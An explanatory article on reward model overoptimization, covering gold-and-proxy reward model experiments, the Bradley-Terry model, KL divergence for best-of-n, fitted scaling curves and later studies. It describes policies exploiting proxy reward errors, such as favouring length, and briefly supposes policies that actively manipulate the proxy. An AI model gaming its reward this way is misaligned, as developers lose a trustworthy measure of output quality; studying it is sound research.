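# Reward model scaling measured with synthetic gold labels, and whether it carries over to human preferences

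## What is a gold reward model, and why let it stand in for people?

A reward model is a language model that scores the responses of another language model. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which someone, usually a person, has labeled the better response. A gold reward model, or gold model, is a large, fixed reward model whose judgments researchers treat as the truth within an experiment. It labels the pairs in place of people, and the researchers train smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels.

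Researchers substitute a gold reward model for people so they can measure things they could not otherwise afford to. Developers have used reward models to train systems for summarization, question answering and general assistance, and they would like to know in advance how much a larger reward model or a larger set of labels would help. Finding out from human labels takes a great many of them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gave that expense as their reason for using a gold model, and later experiments have followed their pattern.

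### From comparisons to a score

The wider method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early and well-documented case, in which researchers at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts. For each post, they gathered summaries from several models, along with the one the post's author had written, and hired labelers to pick the better summary from each pair they were shown. The reward model started as a copy of a language model that could already summarize, and the researchers added an output layer that turns a post and its summary into a single number.

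That number gets its meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If response a has score r_a and response b has score r_b, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_a - r_b))).

Suppose a scores 1.5 and b scores 1.0. The difference is 0.5, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.62 that a labeler picks a. A difference of 2 would give 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. The formula uses only the difference, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and researchers have to choose where to put zero. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written reference summaries scored 0 on average.

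Training fits the reward model's scores to the choices people made. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.47 if the labeler picked a and 0.97 if the labeler picked b. Each training step widens the score difference in favor of the chosen response, and widens it more when the model had given that choice a low probability. The reward model is useful because, after many thousands of comparisons, it can score responses that no person has read.

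Some newer reward models don't output a numerical score. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models that take both responses as input and write a verdict, A or B, in some cases after writing out their reasoning.

### Optimizing a policy, and overdoing it

The policy is the language model that writes the responses. The simplest way to improve its output with a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one without changing the policy's weights. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores each response the policy writes, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Stiennon and colleagues ran a million such episodes for each of their main policies.

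Researchers use KL divergence to measure how far optimization has moved a policy from the initial one. For each response sampled from the optimized policy, they divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the initial one, then take the natural logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over many responses, measured in nats. An unchanged policy has a divergence of 0 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a plain-language account of the mathematics, gives a simple case in which the optimized policy keeps only the initial policy's responses that fall in some subset. The divergence is then minus the logarithm of the probability that a response from the initial policy falls in that subset, so keeping only the top 1% of responses gives about 4.6 nats. Best-of-64 gives about 3.2 nats, and reaching 10 nats by best-of-n takes an n of around 60,000.

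KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point, including changes that don't affect its score. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable gain, so they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between methods. It works well as the horizontal axis when plotting results for a single method.

During reinforcement learning, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score, and this penalty grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. The penalty kept the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also kept the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores were most trustworthy.

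Outside that range the scores can be badly wrong. Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If the longer answer was always the better one in the training comparisons, a reward model can fit them by rewarding length. Optimization then produces longer and longer answers, even after the extra length stops helping. Stiennon and colleagues measured a bias of this sort. They had labelers make small edits that improved summaries, then looked at the cases where the improved version was shorter. People preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the team's larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

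Overoptimization occurs when further optimization raises the reward model's score but worsens the thing the score was meant to track. Stiennon and colleagues observed this in human judgments. They trained a range of policies against one reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and under the heaviest optimization the reward model's scores ran opposite to the labelers' preferences. For summarization and similar settings, OpenAI puts the turning point at around 10 nats of reinforcement learning. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern recurring in RLHF training runs, where the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and decline,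 and high-scoring answers tend to be wordy and confident without being more helpful.

### What a curve costs in human labels

One falling curve shows that overoptimization exists, but a scaling study needs a curve for each reward model size or amount of training data, all precise enough to tell apart. Collecting that many human labels quickly gets expensive.

The differences in accuracy between reward models are small. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. The labels are noisy compared with these gains, since two labelers agreed on the better summary only 72% of the time. Taking the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72%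 to 77%, but it tripled the cost, and the team usually collected one label per comparison.

A study can test all its reward models on a single held-out set of labels, but each optimized policy writes new responses that nobody has judged, so every point on an overoptimization curve needs new labels. Suppose two policies differ by two percentage points in how often people prefer their responses to a reference. For that difference to be twice its standard error, each policy needs about 5,000 labels. A modest study with eight sizes of reward model and ten levels of optimization has 80 policies to judge, so it needs about 400,000 labels, not counting those used for training. The whole summarization dataset that Stiennon and colleagues released has 64,832 comparisons, and labeling the training portion took thousands of hours. In the data behind their final reward models, only 52 comparisons compare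 best-of-512 summaries with the reference summaries, and a preference rate estimated from 52 labels has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

Labelers also join, leave and gain practice, and their criteria may shift over a long project. To check for drift, Stiennon and colleagues included the same kind of control comparison in most batches. They found little, but the checks also used labels.

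A gold model removes nearly all of this expense. It gives the same response the same score every time, and another million scores take only computing time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to label 300,000 comparisons for training. For the evaluation, the gold model scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 prompts, more than a million in total. A person who spent one minute on each response would need about 17,500 hours, or close to nine years of full-time work.

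### The two pipelines side by side

The synthetic experiment copies the human procedure step by step and replaces people at both ends.

| Step | Human pipeline | Synthetic pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Label the training comparisons | People | The gold model |
| Fit a model to those labels | The reward model | The proxy |
| Optimize the policy | Against the reward model's scores | Against the proxy's scores |
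| Judge the optimized policy | People, on its new responses | The gold model, on its new responses |

Human judgment enters the synthetic pipeline only through the data used to train the gold model. Gao and colleagues took their gold model from an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions. Raychev and colleagues trained their own on pairs of Reddit stories, counting the story with more votes as the better one. After training, the gold model is frozen, and no person reads the optimized policies' outputs.

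The difference between a proxy's score and people's judgment of the same response has two parts. The proxy-gold gap is the difference between the proxy's score and the gold model's. Researchers can measure it as precisely as they like at every level of optimization, and a synthetic scaling curve shows how it grows. The gold-human gap is the difference between the gold model's score and people's judgment. The synthetic pipeline can't measure this gap because the same gold model labels the training data and scores the result.

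If a gold model gave too much credit for length, its labels would favor long answers, and so would a proxy trained on those labels. The policy would learn to write longer answers, and its gold score would rise. The researchers would record an improvement where a panel of readers might have found overoptimization. A proxy that matched the gold model more closely would not help, because it would also reproduce the gold model's error more closely.

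Gao and colleagues warned that the synthetic setting might not transfer to the real world, for instance because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. They also noted that their experiments do not capture overoptimization that arises when labelers choose a response that only appears to match what they want, which is just as much a problem when real people supply the labels. They cite earlier work in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

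Aouad and colleagues use "gold reward" for two different things, which makes the gap between them easy to overlook. In the theoretical part of their paper, it is an unobserved quantity that encodes human preferences. In their experiments, it is the output of a particular 70-billion-parameter model, which they observe for every response. A result about the model's output carries over to human preferences only as far as the two agree, including on the unusual responses that heavy optimization produces.

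Evidence on that point is thin, even where researchers have checked the gold model against people. The gold model of Raychev and colleagues agreed with the Reddit vote ordering on 79% of held-out story pairs. As they note, people wrote those stories, so the figure does not show that readers would agree with the gold model about stories from an optimized policy. Testing that would require human ratings of the optimized stories, which researchers use a gold model to avoid collecting. Aouad and colleagues list a test with human preferences among their directions for future work.

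## How is a gold-and-proxy experiment run and scored?

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments, and four years later Aouad and colleagues described that set-up as the closest empirical precedent for their own. Several of its details, such as the labeling rule and the way of measuring optimization, affect how to read the resulting curves.

### The gold model, the labels and the proxies

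The gold model, whose scores count as the truth in this experiment, was a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had already built for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the developers started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public question-answering and reasoning datasets, then trained it on people's comparisons of between four and nine responses to each prompt. They went through the data only once, because further passes quickly made its predictions on held-out comparisons worse. They chose the model's size partly for convenience. A reward model with 175 billion parameters might have predicted people's choices better, but its training was less stable and it would have needed far more computation during reinforcement learning.

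Gao and colleagues also took their prompts from InstructGPT, which cover a broad range of written instructions. Their initial policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on example answers written by people. They used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters for most experiments and repeated a few with 6 billion.

For each comparison, the policy writes two responses to the same prompt, the gold model scores both, and the higher-scoring response gets the label "preferred". The researchers made 100,000 comparisons this way, used 90,000 for training, and held out the other 10,000 to measure each proxy's loss.

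This labeling rule is deterministic. If the gold model scores two responses 0.6 and 0.4, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the first only a 55% chance of being preferred. The rule picks it every time, just as it would if the scores were 3 and -3. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the labels at random, but saw noisier results and kept the deterministic rule.

The proxies have the same GPT-3 architecture, with an added output for the score. They range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, or from one two-thousandth to half the size of the gold model. The researchers also trained two smaller proxies but excluded them because their accuracy was close to chance and they did not fit the trend the others followed. The exclusion is reasonable, because a proxy that barely predicts which response the gold model scores higher provides almost no useful signal for optimization. But it means the published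 trends describe only proxies large enough to learn the task.

### Putting the scores on one scale

The raw scores of two reward models are not comparable. Because the Bradley-Terry formula does not fix a zero point, one proxy's scores might average 4 on ordinary responses and another's -2, even if the two models agree on every pair. Gao and colleagues therefore recentred the scores by subtracting each model's average score for the initial policy's responses from all of that model's scores. Every curve then starts at 0, and a positive score means the model rates the optimized policy above the initial one.

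The researchers also rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. This makes the vertical axis easier to read, because a gold score of 0.5 then means half a standard deviation above the initial policy's average. They later decided that this step was unnecessary but left it in. Rescaling doesn't change any ranking, but readers now need the original standard deviation to convert a gain on the plot into a preference rate. A difference of 1 on the gold model's original scale implies a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response wins, but a difference of 1 on the new scale implies this only if the original standard deviation was 1.

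The proxies need one more correction because their training labels are deterministic. When people label the pairs, how often they disagree determines how far apart the scores should be. If they choose the better response in some kind of pair 55% of the time, for example, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores the two responses 0.2 apart. Deterministic labels contain no such disagreement, so when a proxy can identify which response the gold model scores higher, its loss keeps falling as it moves the two scores further apart, even if the gold model scored them almost equally. The proxy's score differences are then a poor measure of how much higher the gold model scores one response than the other.

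Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy by multiplying all its scores by a constant, chosen to bring the proxy's preference probabilities as close as possible to the gold model's on a validation set. If a proxy typically scores two responses 2 points apart where the gold model scores them 0.5 apart, the constant will be near 0.25. Without this step, the gap between the proxy and gold scores would depend partly on the arbitrary scale the proxy acquired in training. Rescaling lets the researchers treat the gap as a sign of how far the policy has exploited the proxy's mistakes.

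They made all these adjustments after the experiments. For best-of-n the timing makes no difference, since adding a constant or multiplying by a positive one doesn't change which response scores highest. In reinforcement learning the size of the reward could matter in principle. The researchers thought it probably didn't, because Adam, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, largely cancels out the scale of the loss, but they said slight differences were possible.

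### One riddle, up to 30,000 answers

In the best-of-n experiments, the proxy picks one of n answers and the gold model scores it. Gao and colleagues show the results for one prompt, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", using the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| n | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A rambling passage about mussels and clams | -0.1922 | -0.5225 |
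| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.0322 | -0.0165 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.2336 | 0.4828 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.6534 | -0.1543 |
| 100, 300 and 1,000 | A tornado | 0.8968 | -0.3367 |
| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.9003 | 0.2733 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.9527 | 0.5490 |

The proxy score rises whenever a new answer wins, because adding answers to a pool can't lower the highest proxy score in it. The gold score can rise or fall. Here it peaks when the sponge has the highest proxy score, drops for the tornado, then rises again for the bore hole and the pothole.

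Each gold score in the table belongs to a single answer, so the table can't safely show how optimization affects gold scores in general. A researcher who stopped at n = 1,000 would see clear overoptimization after n = 10, while one who continued to n = 30,000 would conclude that more optimization eventually helps. Gao and colleagues point out that individual questions don't follow as clean a trend as averages over many questions. If gold scores have a standard deviation of about 1 across prompts, the standard error of their average is about 0.1 with 100 prompts and about 0.01 with 10,000.

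The last row also shows how the gold model's scores can differ from human judgment. Most people would say the answer to the riddle is a sponge, but the gold model scores the pothole higher, so the pothole counts as the best result in the table.

### Getting more from each sample

The obvious way to estimate the average gold score for best-of-n is to draw n responses, record the gold score of the response the proxy scores highest, and repeat. This is inefficient because each repetition needs n new responses. At n = 1,000, a hundred repetitions for one prompt would take 100,000 responses.

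Gao and colleagues used a better estimator from *WebGPT* (2021), a paper about an OpenAI model that answers questions using a web browser. The researcher draws N responses, where N is at least n, and considers every subset of n responses. In each subset, the response with the highest proxy score is the one that best-of-n would have returned. The estimate is the average of that response's gold score over all the subsets.

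Nobody has to go through the subsets one at a time. Rank the pool by proxy score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest. The response with rank i is the favorite in a subset only if the other n - 1 members all come from the i - 1 responses below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, its weight in the average is

C(i - 1, n - 1) / C(N, n).

With N = 4 and n = 2 there are six possible pairs. The response with rank 1 wins none of them, rank 2 wins one, rank 3 wins two, and rank 4 wins three, so their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

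The first four answers to the riddle can serve as a worked example, if we pretend that they are four fresh draws from the policy. (They aren't, since each of them won a pool of a different size, so the result is only an exercise in arithmetic.) The table already lists them in order of proxy score. The estimated gold score for best-of-2 is

1/6 × (-0.0165) + 2/6 × 0.4828 + 3/6 × (-0.1543) ≈ 0.08.

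The same four answers also give estimates for the other values of n.

| n | Estimated proxy score | Estimated gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | -0.05 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.65 | -0.15 |

Four answers are enough to draw a small overoptimization curve, in which the proxy score keeps rising while the gold score rises and then falls. In the real experiment, researchers use one large pool of answers per prompt to compute the whole curve up to the largest n, then average over prompts.

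The estimator is unbiased because any n responses from a random pool are a random draw of n responses, so the response the proxy scores highest in each subset has the right expected gold score. The estimate is less reliable at the far end of the curve, because when n equals N there is only one subset, and the estimate for that prompt is the gold score of a single response. Neighboring points also share most of their samples, so their errors tend to go in the same direction, and a smooth curve can still be too high or too low over a long stretch.

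*WebGPT* used a second reward model, trained on a separate part of the human data, in place of a gold model. Its scores predicted people's preferences well up to n = 64. The *WebGPT* team expected its scores to be too high at much larger n, because selection would eventually find answers that both reward models overrated. Gao and colleagues don't have this problem within their experiment, since the gold score is correct by definition.

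### How far best-of-n moves the policy

Gao and colleagues plotted the scores against the KL divergence from the initial policy. In a discussion of the paper, they said they chose this measure mostly because earlier work had used it.

For best-of-n there is a formula for the KL divergence, and it follows from a short argument. Give each response a number u, the share of the initial policy's responses that have a lower proxy score. For a response straight from the initial policy, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-n keeps the response with the largest u out of n. The chance that all n values fall below some level t is tⁿ, so the winner's u has density n·tⁿ⁻¹, where the initial policy has density 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, or log n plus n - 1 times the average of log u for the winner. That last average is -1/n, which gives

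KL = log n - (n - 1)/n.

The formula doesn't include the proxy, so every proxy has the same horizontal position for a given n. Best-of-10 is 1.4 nats, best-of-1,000 is about 5.9, and best-of-60,000 is about 10. Once n is large, each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many responses, so best-of-n is an inefficient way to optimize heavily. Gao and colleagues first collected data up to n = 1,000, then went to 60,000 to test a curve they had already chosen.

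The fitted curves are functions of d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows like the square of a distance, so d behaves more like a distance. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a d of about 2.4, and best-of-60,000 has a d of about 3.2.

OpenAI's explanation of the mathematics gives the formula for distributions with no point masses, meaning that no single response has a probability above zero. A real language model can't quite meet this condition, because it can write the same answer twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is in general an upper bound on the KL divergence. The paper gives the example of a policy that has only two possible answers and produces each half the time. Best-of-n can at most raise the better answer's probability from one half to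 1, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69 nats) for any n, while the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

How much this matters depends on how likely the policy is to repeat a response. Beirami and colleagues showed that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n - 1)δ. At n = 60,000 that is about 7 billion times δ, but long responses are extremely improbable. A response of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) in which each token had a probability of one half would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵. If every possible response were at least that improbable, the error would be negligible. A two-word answer such as "A sponge" is far more likely to repeat, so the plotted KL divergence is probably too high for prompts with short answers. An error in the formula would stretch the horizontal axis and could alter the shape of the fitted curve,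 but it wouldn't affect comparisons between proxies at the same n.

### The reinforcement learning arm

Gao and colleagues also optimized policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each training step. In their setup, the training objective gives no further incentive to change a token's probability once it has moved more than 20% from its value under a recent version of the policy.

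There is no formula for the KL divergence in this case, so researchers have to estimate it from sampled responses. It rose throughout training, roughly in proportion to the square of the number of steps, so a single run yields a whole curve of proxy and gold scores at increasing levels of optimization.

Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty, which Stiennon and colleagues had relied on, to zero in all but one set of runs. In that set, they varied the penalty's strength and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably raising the gold score. Because this widened the gap between the two scores, the researchers left the penalty out of their other runs.

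The researchers were cautious about this result because they had some evidence that it could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They mostly used PPO's default settings and noted that others might produce different trends. Even with the explicit penalty at zero, PPO's limit on step size indirectly restrains the KL divergence. This indirect restraint appeared to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

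Curves from reinforcement learning and best-of-n don't line up when plotted against KL. Gao and colleagues got a closer match by plotting the gold score against the proxy score, which both methods directly optimize. On that plot, reinforcement learning at first needs a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaks higher.

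## How does the size of the proxy change the outcome?

In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, and varied only the size of the proxy. Under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell. With a larger proxy, the score peaked higher, and the policy moved further from its starting point before the decline began.

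### A curve for each optimizer

Two short formulas describe the gold scores. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, then

best-of-n: R = d(α - βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α - β log d).

R is the average gold score, set to 0 for the initial policy. The researchers fitted α and β separately for each optimizer and let them vary with the proxy. In both formulas, α drives the rise in R and β drives the decline, so a larger β makes the curve turn down sooner.

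They found the formulas by trying different ones on all their curves. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, and they say it probably doesn't hold there. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) gives a finite slope but was substantially worse at predicting scores further out. They also tried d(α - βd^γ), which has a third coefficient to fit. The best fits had small values of γ, where d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, so the curve is almost the same as the logarithmic one.

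Aouad and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason for the early rise in proportion to d. Suppose the gold scores of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A general inequality then limits the gain in average gold score at a KL divergence of K to

K/t + tσ²/2

for any positive t. The limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), or about 1.4σd. No method of optimization can gain more than that, however good its proxy. The normal distribution is an idealization. For the four prompts whose gold scores Aouad and colleagues examined in detail, the distributions had longer tails on the low side. And because the result is only an upper limit, it doesn't explain why gold scores eventually fall.

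*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) works out when the true reward has a turning point under best-of-n and related methods. Besides rising and then falling, the reward can fall first and rise later. The formulas of Gao and colleagues can't produce a fall followed by a rise if α and β are both positive.

Both best-of-n coefficients change smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the size of the proxy. Going from 3 million to 30 million parameters therefore changes β by about as much as going from 30 million to 300 million. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could fit every proxy with the same α and vary only β. At d = 1, log d is zero and R equals α, so all the fitted curves have the same height at 1 nat and separate after that.

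With either optimizer, β falls as the proxy grows. This trend can't continue indefinitely. If β falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in size, it reaches zero at some finite size, and the best-of-n formula then has no peak. β may also fall partly because proxies copy the gold model more completely as they approach its size.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000 well. This is strong evidence for the formula over that range, although d increases only from 2.4 to 3.2 across it. The test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker, because the researchers chose this formula after seeing data from the later part of the curves. They then fitted the early part of each curve and checked the fit against the rest.

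The proxy scores were harder to fit. Under best-of-n, the proxy score rose almost linearly with d, but it curved enough that a straight line fitted poorly. The formulas for the gold score, refitted to the proxy score, had a much smaller β and consistently underestimated the proxy score at larger KL divergences. This limits how useful the scaling laws are in practice, because a developer can see the proxy score but has no gold score. To know how far to discount a given proxy score, the developer would need a reliable formula for both.

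### Where the gold score peaks

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α - 2βd, so the peak is at

d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β.

For reinforcement learning the slope is α - β log d - β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β - 1), where R = βd.

Gao and colleagues give the formula α/2β in the caption to their plot of predicted maximum gold scores for best-of-n, but that is the location of the peak, not its height. The two are equal only when α is 2.

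The following numbers are invented to show how the peak depends on β. In every row α = 1.

| Optimizer | β | d at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.2 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-n | 0.1 | 5 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 20.1 | 403 | 5.02 |

Halving β doubles the height of the best-of-n peak and quadruples the KL divergence needed to reach it. Going from 6.25 to 25 nats raises the required n from about 1,400 to about 200 billion responses per prompt. At n = 60,000, the curve with β = 0.1 has reached 2.16 and is still rising. A researcher using such a proxy would never observe overoptimization under best-of-n, and could only extrapolate the peak of 2.5 from the formula.

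Under reinforcement learning, the location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so small errors in the fit can shift the predicted peak a lot. If the researcher in the last row estimated β as 0.2375 instead of 0.25, a 5% error, the predicted peak would move from 403 nats to about 615.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new labels and training a new reward model partway through reinforcement learning. Suppose developers split a total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each stage gains (d/k)(α - β log(d/k)), and the total is

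R = d(α - β log d + β log k).

The new labels add βd log k to the gold score, because each stage starts again on the steep early part of the curve. Using two stages instead of one would raise the gold score in the table's third row from 1.36 to about 2.3. The gain can't keep growing with k, because the formula breaks down at short distances. Gao and colleagues left testing their assumptions to later work.

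### What α and β may measure

Gao and colleagues connect α with noise in the proxy's scores and β with the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data. They base this reading on a taxonomy of Goodhart's law by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

The argument about noise starts from a simple model. Let X be a response's gold score and let the proxy's score be X + Z, where Z is an error independent of X. If both are normally distributed, the average gold score of responses with a proxy score of c is

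E[X] + (c - E[X] - E[Z]) × Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end is the share of the variance in proxy scores that comes from differences in gold score. It is the slope from an ordinary linear regression of gold score on proxy score, because the covariance of X with X + Z is Var(X) and the variance of X + Z is Var(X) + Var(Z). If both averages are 0, gold scores have a variance of 1, and the errors have a variance of 0.5, then the fraction is 2/3, and responses with a proxy score of 3 have an average gold score of 2. The average gold score is one point lower because selecting for a high proxy score favors responses whose errors happened to be positive.

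Noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall. The fraction is a fixed number above zero, so a higher proxy score means a higher gold score on average, even if the gain is smaller than it looks. Gold scores fell in the experiments, so this noise can't be the whole explanation.

The argument depends on how the errors are distributed. Gao and colleagues prove it for normal errors and, approximately, for errors that stay within a small range. Suppose instead that the proxy mistakenly adds 20 points to one response in a million, regardless of its quality. A proxy score near 20 almost always comes from that mistake, so responses with such scores are no better than average. Enough optimization would select these responses, and the gold score would fall back toward its starting value. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that errors outside their assumptions could explain the decline.

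They think the main cause is that optimization moves the policy away from the kinds of responses the proxy was trained on. A proxy that rewards length, for example, could fail in this way. If β measures this failure, its decline with proxy size means larger proxies score unfamiliar responses more reliably.

Gao and colleagues interpret α by comparing slopes. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, and so does the αd part of the gold score. If the proxy score rose by 1.2 per unit of d and α were 0.8, they would attribute the difference of 0.4 to noise.

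This reading of α is less convincing than the researchers' reading of β. As they note, a feature that merely accompanies good answers would look much like noise in these experiments. Also, if α measured how noisy a proxy's scores are, it should depend on proxy size under both optimizers. But with the same set of proxy sizes, α depends on size under best-of-n and hardly at all under reinforcement learning. One reason may be that α means different things in the two formulas. It is the initial slope in the best-of-n formula and the height of the curve at 1 nat in the reinforcement learning formula.

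The taxonomy also covers policies that actively manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were not capable enough to do this, and cautioned that the scaling laws might not hold for models that are.

### Does a larger policy overoptimize sooner?

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the gold score's peak depends on the policy, since a more capable policy might find a proxy's mistakes sooner. They optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy. Both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same size. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. Its KL divergence also grew less over the same number of training steps. Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

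The researchers suggest a possible explanation. Other work has shown that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is equivalent to Bayesian inference, with the initial policy as the prior. A larger policy might be a better prior because it models the human-written demonstrations more accurately, without optimizing any harder against the reward model.

Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, and the later evidence is mixed. Raychev and colleagues trained policies of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters against a 4-billion-parameter proxy. When the proxy wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the two smallest policies got their best gold ratings around step 460, near the end of training. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the largest around step 130. Larger policies may have exploited the proxy sooner, as the researchers suggest. They may also have moved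 further with each step, in which case the peaks could still fall at similar KL divergences. When the proxy gave only a verdict, larger policies got higher gold ratings.

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports more direct evidence that the safe amount of KL depends on the policy. Its experiments used policies from Pythia, a family of open models. Under a training method that doesn't penalize distance from the initial policy, the policy with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely at KL divergences that caused no immediate collapse in those with 1 billion and 6.9 billion. Because the middle-sized policy did worst, these runs don't show a simple effect of size, but they do suggest that a turning point measured on one policy may not apply to another.

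### Best-of-n, reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

The gold score takes more KL to rise, and more to fall again, under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. Gao and colleagues attribute this to how each method searches. Best-of-n chooses among responses sampled from the initial policy, so it stays close to that policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy at each step, starting from the result of the previous step, so the changes accumulate.

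Some changes to a policy, such as a switch from American to British spelling, may increase KL divergence without raising the proxy or gold score. A small, targeted change could alter the policy's behavior a great deal while adding little KL.

Aouad and colleagues idealized reinforcement learning as the policy with the highest average proxy score for a given KL divergence. Its probabilities come from multiplying each response's initial probability by the exponential of a constant times the response's proxy score, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. If a real training run reaches the same average score with a larger KL divergence, the extra divergence wasn't needed for that score.

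Errors in measuring the KL of best-of-n are unlikely to explain the difference between the optimizers. The usual formula gives an upper bound, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also notes, so best-of-n may use even less KL than the formula suggests. The size of the difference could still depend on the reinforcement learning settings.

When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. If that holds generally, a penalty can stop the policy near the peak of the scaling curve but can't raise the peak. Choosing the right strength requires knowing where the peak is, which can't be determined from the proxy score.

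Later experiments are consistent with this account but don't settle it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) prevented overoptimization of a single proxy with a large KL penalty, but this significantly reduced the gold score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) saw no improvement from a KL penalty and left it out by default. Neither result shows whether runs with different penalties have the same gold score at the same KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues claimed.

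### Later tests of the size trend

Gao and colleagues' results looked similar in the WebGPT question-answering setting. Coste and colleagues reproduced the best-of-n pattern with open models, and Raychev and colleagues found that larger proxies generally trained policies with higher gold ratings. Aouad and colleagues used proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to test how results depend on the number of comparisons, but did not fit α and β by size.

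*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Performance still got worse at higher KL divergences, often before the end of the first pass through the data. Overoptimization therefore doesn't require a separate proxy, but these methods can't show the effect of making the proxy larger while keeping the policy the same size.

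Liu and colleagues found that a larger proxy can do worse than a smaller one of a different kind. Their gold model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, scored each response from 0 to 9. They trained proxies of up to 14 billion parameters on these scores and used them to optimize several policies, including an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A 14-billion-parameter proxy that scored responses immediately led to severe overoptimization of the Llama policy, while a 4-billion-parameter proxy that reasoned before scoring produced a policy with high gold scores.

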